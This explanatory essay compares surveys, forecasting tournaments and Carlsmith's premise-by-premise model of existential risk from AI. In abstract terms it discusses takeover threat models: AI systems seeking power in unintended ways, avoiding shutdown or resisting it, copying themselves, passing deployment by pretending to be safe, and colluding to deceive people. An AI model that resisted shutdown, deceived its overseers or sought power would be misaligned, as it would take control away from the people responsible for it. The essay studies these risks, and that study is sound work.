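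None of the wordings specifies how much safety work the respondent should expect. Elsewhere in the survey, 70% of those who answered wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more than it did then, and 8% wanted it prioritized less. A respondent who expected society to prioritize it more could reasonably give a lower risk than one who only wanted that.

### Earlier arrival, same risk

The surveys asked nearly identical questions over seven years, which allows a rough check on whether beliefs about timing and danger move together. In 2016, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2061. Six years later, the date had hardly changed. Grace (2022) pointed out in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that the expected wait had shrunk from 45 years to 37, mostly because six years had passed. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT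 and GPT-4 were launched, the date moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047.

The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2016 and 2023. This is consistent with respondents assuming that HLMI exists, as the question told them to, because news that it will come sooner then needn't change their answer. But such news should have raised the estimates of those who think an early arrival leaves too little time for safety research. Perhaps few respondents held this view, or perhaps the rise was too small to shift the median from a popular round number.

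At least one of the timing forecasts has proved too slow. In 2023, respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reported that Anthropic's AI model Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem. The error seems to be general. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that AI experts had expected too little, though they did better than superforecasters.

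Errors about timing matter most for estimates of the risk by a near date. The 5% estimate for HLMI isn't tied to a date, but it could still be wrong because researchers who misjudge how fast AI systems improve may also misjudge how hard those systems will be to control.

### The 85% who did not reply

The team invited Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, to take part in 2023, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk" point of view, and argues that such questions promote the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. If other sceptics declined for the same reason, the sample overrepresents people who are worried.

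Grace doubts that this explains the results. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known that the survey would ask about extinction, which first came up on the third page of questions. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, having seen at most three pages. Among people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end of the survey. Even if the missing 5% were the least worried people, and the least worried 5% of those remaining then skipped the extinction question, the true median would be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is also 5%.

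Grace's best evidence against selection bias comes from people with no particular interest in the subject. The team asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose the top option, which described the topic as a particular interest of theirs, so committed safety researchers can't have made up much of the sample. Those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little" are unlikely to have joined the survey to raise the alarm, and their median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

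Leaving out the enthusiasts deals well with the suspicion that worried people were especially likely to respond. But it can't correct for the absence of informed sceptics who never replied, such as Dietterich, who has presumably given AI's effects some thought. Grace knows of a few cases like his, and mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that such people could be around 10% of non-respondents, though she thinks the real share is probably lower.

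The published figures can be used to calculate how many sceptics among the non-respondents would change the result. In the HLMI question, 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Suppose that 10% of the non-respondents are sceptics who would all have answered below 5%, and that everyone else invited resembles the respondents. Then about 53% of all invitees would answer 5% or more, and the median would still be 5%. If sceptics made up 16% of the non-respondents, the share would drop to half, and with any more of them the median would fall below 5%. The result therefore holds under Grace's high guess, but by a small margin. The mean is less sensitive to sceptics. If those 16% had all answered zero, it would drop from 9% to about 7.8%.

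Other gaps in the sample are small or bias the results in different directions. Grace and colleagues conclude in the journal version of their paper that most groups replied at similar rates. Women were about two-thirds as likely to reply as the average person invited and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they were only about a tenth of those invited. People who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia were also somewhat less likely to reply, and they gave higher medians for extinction or disempowerment, so correcting for their lower response rate might make the sample look more worried.

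Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average, but 59% of those who did gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, almost the same share as in the full sample. The share was lower, at 48%, among respondents who had spent 20 years or more in their current field, so their median estimate was below 5%.

Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, but an expected rate of only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. The 15% response rate here is respectable by that standard. The results could still be biased because most people didn't respond, but the low rate alone doesn't prove that they are.

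### Asking without mentioning extinction

Dietterich's complaint about the questions themselves is harder to test with this survey, because all four versions of the risk question mention extinction. If the word raises people's estimates, it will have raised them in every version.

In the summer of 2024, researchers at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" The survey had 4,260 respondents. In UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team answers the title question with "Our survey suggests not". The team also told Tech Brew (2025) that "distance lends enchantment" in AI, meaning that the researchers closest to the technology are less certain about it than the company leaders and self-proclaimed experts who dominate public debate.

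The two surveys conflict less than their headlines suggest, because a person's greatest worry may not be the worst outcome they consider possible. Someone may name misinformation as their greatest worry because it is already happening, and also think there is a 5% chance of human extinction. The 2023 respondents appear to have thought much this way. When 1,345 of them rated 11 dangers over the next thirty years, the share with substantial or extreme concern was 86% for false information such as deepfakes, the highest for any item, and about 73% for AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses.

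The UCL result does support a weaker form of Dietterich's complaint. Extinction doesn't seem to be a prominent concern for most AI researchers, and many of those who gave AI Impacts a probability for it may have made one up on the spot. Such an answer can be sincere, but it rests on less thought than one from someone who has worked through the arguments.

The UCL survey has its own weaknesses as a measure of what researchers believe. Grace, who has a stake in the comparison, notes that its response rate was 4%, and that the team chose whom to invite by a less transparent method and apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires.

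### What separates the worried from the unworried

A smaller survey of 111 AI experts in 2025 looked for the source of the disagreement. It found that 78% thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but far fewer knew the arguments for that concern. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. The usual example is self-preservation, since a system can't achieve its final goal if it has been switched off.

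The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with concepts like this one. The paper suggests that communication about AI safety should therefore start by explaining the basic ideas. That would help if unfamiliarity causes the lack of concern, but the lack of concern may instead cause the unfamiliarity, because people who find the subject alarming have more reason to read about it. Researchers could test this by explaining the concepts to a random half of a group of experts and then asking the whole group how concerned they are.

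The 2023 survey offers a partial substitute, because one question explained instrumental convergence without naming it. Respondents read a summary by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that people may fail to give a highly capable system the right objective, and that the system will then protect its own existence and acquire resources to achieve the wrong one. Of the 1,322 people who answered, 86% said the argument points to a real problem of at least moderate importance, and 54% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field.

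Yet only about three in ten of those who then compared it with other problems in AI thought it more valuable to work on today, even though 57% thought it harder. So a researcher can agree with the argument and still prefer to work on something else. Some may think it is too early to make progress on the problem, and explaining the concept to them again probably wouldn't change much.

The finding about familiarity also seems at odds with Grace's, in which people who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as the full sample. The two don't strictly conflict, because the familiarity finding is about general concern, not a probability. Grace also compared these people with the full sample, which includes them, rather than with those who had thought about the subject most.

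### People who work on AI safety

People who work on AI safety give the highest estimates. In February 2026, 59 AI safety leaders connected with an event on existential risk gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for an existential catastrophe before 2100. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4% for the next 100 years. The safety leaders' estimates were higher even though they covered a shorter period.

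Who attended the event probably explains much of it. One critic objected that the organisers had heavily selected attendees who agreed with the views of a few closely connected organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. An organiser replied that this was fair, given the event's topic. The critic also pointed out that several popular memos on the reading list, written by prominent people, had urged attendees to prioritise the danger of humans using AI to seize power, and that some attendees took the survey after reading them. The organiser accepted this but doubted that the memos had influenced people as strongly as the critic implied.

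People usually go into AI safety because they already believe the risk is high, so their high estimates partly reflect self-selection that happens before any organiser invites them. They have also spent far longer on the arguments than a typical machine-learning author, who may have spent a minute on the question and has professional reasons to hope the risk is low. These differences don't show which group's estimates are more accurate.

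If the 59 safety leaders read the same memos and talk mostly to one another, they are likely to share mistakes, and averaging their answers won't remove shared mistakes. Superforecasters, most of whom have no career in AI to defend, have given much lower estimates than either group.

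## What do forecasting tournaments and structured debates add?

The best-known superforecaster estimates come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute had experts and superforecasters argue with each other, expecting their estimates to converge. Scott Alexander reports in *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that they did not.

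### Four stages and two kinds of score

The 89 experts included AI researchers, specialists in biological, nuclear and climate risks, and people who study threats to humanity in general. They had volunteered, and many came from the effective altruism community. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, according to a passage from the tournament report discussed by readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

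The tournament had four stages:

1. Each participant made forecasts alone.
2. Participants joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and compared their reasoning.
3. The organizers merged expert teams with superforecaster teams, so the two groups now had to argue with each other.
4. Each merged team read another team's written case, and everyone settled on final forecasts.

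The last forecasts date from 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The organizers could score forecasts about the next few years against what happened. For dates after 2030, they used reciprocal scoring. Suppose Priya thinks there is a 20% chance that AI causes extinction by 2100, but expects the median superforecaster to say 1% and the median expert to say 5%. She submits all three numbers, and her score depends only on how close the 1% and the 5% are to the real medians. So she has no reason to move her own forecast toward the crowd's, but she also earns nothing if it is right.

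The case for reciprocal scoring rests on an experiment by Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), who used questions with answers they could check. They randomly assigned some forecasters to be scored on predicting other people's forecasts and others to be scored on predicting the outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than a control group that was scored on neither. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people work harder at a forecast, but weaker evidence that it works for events in 2100, because all the forecasters may be wrong in the same way.

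In the tournament, people who were better at predicting others' forecasts also gave lower estimates of the risk. The median superforecaster put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, but among the fifth of superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores the median was 0.088%. This does not show that the low estimates are more accurate. Hadshar points out that superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who have often discussed forecasts with one another. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that people who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. If people generally assume that others think as they do, those with low estimates will score well whenever the median is low, whether or not it is right.

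### What the two groups predicted

As before, a catastrophe means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people survive.

| Caused by AI, by 2100 | Median AI expert | Median superforecaster | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, at 4%, but much less likely to cause extinction, at 0.074%. For AI, their median estimate for extinction is about 18% of their median estimate for catastrophe, compared with about 2% for nuclear weapons. Dividing medians is a rough method, but the difference is large enough to suggest that superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe would be unusually likely to lead to extinction.

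The two groups agreed more about priorities than about probabilities. When the organizers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the different risks, both groups gave AI the largest share each time. But when participants had to allocate $50 billion as if nobody was spending anything on these risks, superforecasters put nuclear risk first in the final survey. They may have thought AI deserved less money than nuclear risk in total but was more neglected in 2022.

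### Assuming that AGI arrives by 2070

A follow-up survey asked for extinction estimates on the assumption that advanced AI exists, which the tournament had not done. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world just as profoundly. It also asked about "transformative AI", defined as AI that causes world output in some year to exceed its previous peak by more than 15%.

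| Median probability of extinction | 78 superforecasters | 21–23 AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, from AI, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| By 2100, given transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| By 2200, given transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

The first row differs from the tournament's headline medians because it includes only people who answered the follow-up survey.

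Taken at face value, superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate for 2100 when told to assume AGI, and experts tripled theirs. The experts' median fell from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times when both groups assumed AGI, so different expectations about timing would explain some of the disagreement, but not most of it. The ratio falls to three when they assume transformative AI, but that experts' median comes from only 23 people, so a few of them could have moved it a long way.

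The comparison may be misleading, because the follow-up question, as Hadshar quotes it, asked for "the probability of human extinction" without saying that AI had to be the cause. In the main tournament, the median superforecaster had already put extinction from *any* cause by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert had put it at 6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. These figures are the same as the follow-up answers for AGI. Respondents who took the question literally may have included nuclear war and pandemics in their estimates, so assuming AGI may have raised those estimates much less than the table suggests.

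### Why the debate changed so little

The groups disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the beginning on the questions that had divided them most, including extinction from AI. Morris, in a post written with the institute, adds that experts and superforecasters often gave similar answers to the short-run questions the organizers had chosen as early warning signs. If both sides expect the same events by 2030, those events won't show who is right about 2100.

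Several participants blamed the format. By the time experts and superforecasters met, they had already been working for months, and nobody had to post in the forum. One participant said only about a third of their group joined the discussion. Another remembered forecasts that gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. A reader of the announcement cited dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, thought the debate was spread too thinly over 59 questions and stopped being useful after a couple of weeks. He would have preferred to concentrate on a few disputed points, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

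The background material may have influenced the numbers too. It listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, and four of them were 5%. One reader suggested that the experts had stayed close to that figure without noticing. This is plausible, because when the institute tested answer formats on the public, it found that examples and wording can shift such estimates enormously. But many of the experts had formed their views long before the tournament.

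### The first 38 results

The Forecasting Research Institute reviewed the 38 short-run questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, with superforecasters underestimating it more. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| What AI systems achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
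| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Across all 38 questions, however, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The experts had expected faster progress in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology, where both groups expected too much. For example, machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the median expert had predicted 0.60 million and the median superforecaster 0.32 million.

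Individuals in both groups did worse than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. These rules are hard to beat when most questions concern slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that don't happen. They are little help in forecasting extinction, because there is no trend to extend.

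The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their long-run estimates. The most accurate quarter did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of existential risk than the least accurate quarter. The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run estimates to trust.

Superforecasters' errors about speed are still a reason to raise their estimates of AI risk, but perhaps not by much. Even when told to assume AGI by 2070, the median superforecaster in the follow-up survey put the chance of extinction by 2100 at only 1%. Someone who thinks that number is too low has to argue that superforecasters also misjudged how dangerous AGI would be. The 38 results provide no direct evidence about that.

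### A longer argument between fewer people

Another reason the tournament hadn't changed minds, Alexander suggested, was that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before and had to absorb them while working on a dozen other questions. In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with 22 people and one subject. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call this an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree to describe each other's views fairly and to look together for evidence that would change their minds.

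The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasons well. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the institute expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of the concerned participants. Because the institute chose both groups for their disagreement, neither median represents a wider population.

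Sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from organizations such as DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and both had to summarize the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
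|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The debate explains little of even the small fall in the second row. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said the reason was how governments and the public had responded to GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more likely. These three had come to expect more safety effort, not to see the technology itself as safer. Since the question didn't specify how much safety effort to assume, their estimates of the risk fell.

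Both groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap between their estimates. The strict definition of existential catastrophe, which excludes disasters that leave a few million survivors, doesn't explain it either. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the groups' median estimates were still 32% and 1%.

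Doubts about whether advanced AI will be built also explain very little of the disagreement. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI will outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. If all the danger comes from such AI, dividing the final risk estimates by these figures gives the risk if it is built, which is about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group, so the gap is as wide as before.

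The groups disagreed about how much would follow, and how soon. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, not far below the concerned group's 40%. These numbers are higher partly because of the longer period and partly because the question also counted the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being. Still, the sceptics' 30% estimate makes their label slightly misleading, and one of them wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

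Rosenberg and colleagues trace some of the remaining disagreement to beliefs that have little to do with AI. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. A two-month debate about AI is unlikely to change anyone's starting point. People resist changing their minds on other subjects too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, found that about 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and the rest said it was complicated.

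### How much one answer is worth

Participants also searched for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates for 2100. From about 250 ideas, the institute selected 33 for quick ten-minute forecasts and developed a few of the best for longer study. For each one, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and what they would then believe about the risk. A consistent person's estimates must satisfy this equation:

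P(catastrophe) = P(yes) × P(catastrophe, given yes) + P(no) × P(catastrophe, given no)

The report by Rosenberg and colleagues gives an example of a concerned participant whose risk estimate starts at 25%. The participant considers a yes-or-no question, such as whether researchers will make a major advance in controlling AI, and gives "yes" a 20% chance. The participant's risk estimate would fall to 6.2% if the answer is yes and rise to 29.7% if it is no.

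0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

The average must equal 25%. If it were 20%, the participant would have reason to lower the estimate before learning the answer. The participant still expects the estimate to move, either down by 18.8 points or up by 4.7.

The value of information of a question measures how much its answer should change a person's belief, on average. The natural yardstick is an oracle that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. Rosenberg and colleagues rate questions like the one above as at least 5–10% as informative as the oracle. Entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, gives a similar result for this example:

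H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is zero at 0% and 100%, and highest at 50%. At 25% it is about 0.81 bits, all of which the oracle would remove. Learning the answer to the question lowers the participant's entropy to about 0.77 bits on average, which removes about 0.04 bits, or 5% of the uncertainty.

A dramatic event has no value of information if it wouldn't change a forecaster's estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab* gives the example of Eve, a sceptic who puts the probability of doom at 3%. She thinks there is a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030, but her estimate of doom would be the same whether or not it happened. An event that would change her mind completely might also have little value of information if she thinks it almost certainly won't happen.

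One of the best questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics, who wanted demonstrations more than theory, would worry more if the answer was yes, and the concerned group would be reassured if years passed without these abilities appearing. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average shrink the gap only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

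For the most part, the two groups expected different evidence to change their views. The most informative questions for the concerned group were about preventing misalignment, while those for the sceptics were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Neither group expected near-term economic effects or many measures of AI progress to change its views much. Participants also expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030. That could be sensible, since trusted colleagues may know something new, but it could also stop a whole group from changing its view if everyone waits for someone else to do so first.

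### Growing better questions

The Forecasting Research Institute has also tried to improve the questions before anyone debates them. Its *Conditional Trees* tests a method in which an interviewer asks an expert to name an early event that would change their estimate of the risk, then to assume it has happened and name the next important event. The interviewer repeats this for both outcomes, the event happening and not happening, to produce a branching diagram with a probability at each point.

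For instance, an expert might start with a 10% risk of extinction and a 25% chance that, by 2028, a widely used AI system will resist being shut down. If it does, the risk rises to 22%, and if it doesn't, it falls to 6%. On the first branch, the expert sees a 40% chance of a treaty by 2030 that limits the most powerful systems. The risk would be 10% with the treaty and 30% without it. The tree shows what worries the expert, and that the original 10% already included a guess about how governments would respond.

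The institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and drew 75 questions from the results. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much each answer would change their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. On average, the tree questions that would resolve in 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. This is a large improvement, but the popular questions were a weak baseline. The two camps' cruxes overlapped little in the adversarial collaboration, so worried experts might have ranked the questions quite differently from these superforecasters.

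### Asking the same panel again and again

A tournament records what people believed at one time, and the 2022 forecasts are now out of date. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced monthly surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, which the institute plans to run for three years to keep its forecasts current.

Predictions about other people's answers are easily confused with beliefs about the world. The Forecasting Research Institute made this mistake early on, when it asked panelists to predict how the panel would later judge the pace of AI progress and first presented their answers as probabilities of each pace. A person who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. Readers noticed the error and the institute corrected its report, according to a discussion under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

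The ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered catastrophic risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the slow scenario describes AI that is no more than a capable assistant by 2030. In the rapid one, AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. Experts gave these median probabilities that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years:

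| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by five for the two later dates and by more than twelve for 2030. Panelists on both sides explained that fast progress leaves less time for governments and society to adapt. The slow scenario specifies nothing after 2030, so powerful AI could still arrive after that, and the 2% includes disasters from systems built decades later.

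The threshold is the same as in the 2022 tournament, where the median AI expert put the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 at 12% without assuming anything about progress. The panel's median is slightly lower, even assuming rapid progress. But the panel consists of different people, and the tournament's experts came disproportionately from effective altruism, so the lower median doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

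The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow. The institute calculated this share for each person before taking the median, which avoids the errors of dividing one median by another.

Superforecasters no longer look like the optimists when the threshold for harm is much lower. The panel also estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. So superforecasters expect serious accidents and attacks, but their estimates of extinction are low because they doubt that these will grow into something that kills a large part of humanity.

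Some panelists expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before AI could kill 10% of humanity, but others were less confident. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The order did not count as a restriction on initial release because Anthropic had already released the models.

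The panel's two scenarios specify how capable AI becomes but not what governments and companies do to make it safe. An expert who answers 10% for the rapid scenario may be assuming strict regulation or almost none. Morris had recommended asking how likely a disaster is if society follows a particular policy, and the institute later did this for biological risk in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*.

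## How is a risk estimate built from a chain of conditional steps?

A panelist's answer of "10%" doesn't show what events that person imagines leading to the catastrophe. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021), working at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, spelled out the events for one kind of AI catastrophe. He divided it into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

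Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or political persuasion, that make plans and carry them out, and that understand what they could gain by having power over people. He calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". The danger is that such a system will seek power in ways nobody intended, because power is useful for almost any objective. The argument doesn't cover disasters in which people deliberately misuse AI.

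| Premise, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 13.5% |
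| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first number is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, and he encourages readers who disagree to use their own. He gives the second premise 80% because planning and strategic awareness seem useful for many jobs. He withholds the other 20% mostly because companies might be able to do those jobs with collections of specialized systems instead.

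Carlsmith had the most trouble with the third premise. Developers choose systems that behave well in training, but they don't directly control or understand the objectives those systems end up with. So he expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. But developers only need a system that won't seek power in the situations it actually meets, and he is much less sure how difficult that is. A dangerous system might get deployed by pretending to be safe, but he considers this a fairly specific behavior that people will be watching for.

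He gives the fifth premise only 40% because a trillion dollars in damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of humans losing control. He admits he hasn't thought much about the sixth.

### Assuming that the AI is feasible

Carlsmith's 5% includes a 35% chance that nobody can build APS systems by 2070. Assuming the first premise removes that chance:

0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 7.9%

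As before, this makes an unconditional estimate conditional, but here the condition is only that people *can* build the AI. Assuming strong incentives as well brings the risk to 9.9%. Both figures still cover only the period up to 2070, and Carlsmith says a later date would raise his estimate.

Carlsmith's probabilities for the third, fourth and fifth premises depend on how much safety effort he expects, though none of the premises specifies an amount. For the third, he notes that researchers have 50 years to make progress, and that regulation and liability will discourage companies from deploying systems they aren't sure about. For the fourth, he expects smaller accidents to come first as warnings, so a trillion-dollar failure would happen only if people didn't respond to them well enough. For the fifth, he imagines recalls, new laws, international agreements and perhaps global bans on some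 systems, any of which might stop the problem from growing. These three premises reduce the product from 52% to 5.4%. Someone who expected much more or much less safety effort could agree with Carlsmith about the technology and still get a very different result.

In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. The note has no new values for the premises, but he must have changed his mind about more than when the AI will be feasible, because raising that first premise to 100% would give only 7.9%. He had never claimed much precision. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

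### What the reviewers put in

Open Philanthropy invited other people to review the report and estimate the probability of each premise themselves, and twelve allowed it to publish their reviews. Their overall estimates of the risk by 2070 range from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 3% and a mean of about 17%. Two reviewers, Nate Soares and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, account for most of the mean.

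The lowest estimate is from the philosopher David Thorstad, who gave the third premise 0.1% and the fifth 0.5%. Thorstad has since developed one of the objections behind those numbers in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). The argument needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, and Thorstad finds that none of the leading defenses establishes one. But the lack of proof for a premise is not enough to show that its probability is as low as 0.1%.

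The table compares some of the reviewers with Carlsmith and with a group of superforecasters who answered the same questions later.

| | Feasible | Incentives | Safe version much harder | $1 trillion failure | Humanity loses power | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
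| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | No answer | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Superforecasters, 2023 (medians) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

Wallace and the anonymous engineer both arrived at 2%, but for different reasons. Wallace doubts that anyone will be able to build APS systems by 2070. The engineer is fairly sure that someone will, but expects people to learn from early accidents and prevent a trillion-dollar failure. If both learned that APS systems will be feasible by 2070, Wallace's estimate would rise to about 17% and the engineer's only to about 2.5%.

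Several of the reviewers' disagreements are about safety effort. Soares expects governments and companies to respond so incompetently that people could fail even if the technical problem isn't very hard. He also thinks there may be few useful warnings, because to provide one, an AI has to be capable enough to do great damage but not so capable that nobody can stop it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who put the overall risk at 0.5%, thinks people could correct a failure fairly easily, with help from other AI systems and controls on computing power, unless AI improves very suddenly or many systems have long been colluding to deceive people.

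### The superforecasters' version

With funding from Open Philanthropy, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters about the same premises. The forecasters first worked alone, then questioned one another on a shared platform, and made their final updates in May 2023.

Carlsmith's first three premises describe how a dangerous situation arises, and the last three describe it getting out of hand. Multiplying the superforecasters' medians for the first three gives 42%, compared with Carlsmith's 21%. For the last three, the product is 0.5% for the superforecasters and 25% for Carlsmith. So the superforecasters thought tempting but unsafe AI was more likely than Carlsmith did, but they were much more confident that people would cope with it. Their low overall estimate comes from the last three steps, where safety effort matters most.

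The superforecasters' answer on the sixth premise also lowers their estimate. They gave only a 40% chance that a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith points out that this is largely a question of ethics, and a good record of predicting elections doesn't make someone an authority on it. Replacing their 40% with his 95% would raise the product of their medians from 0.2% to 0.5%.

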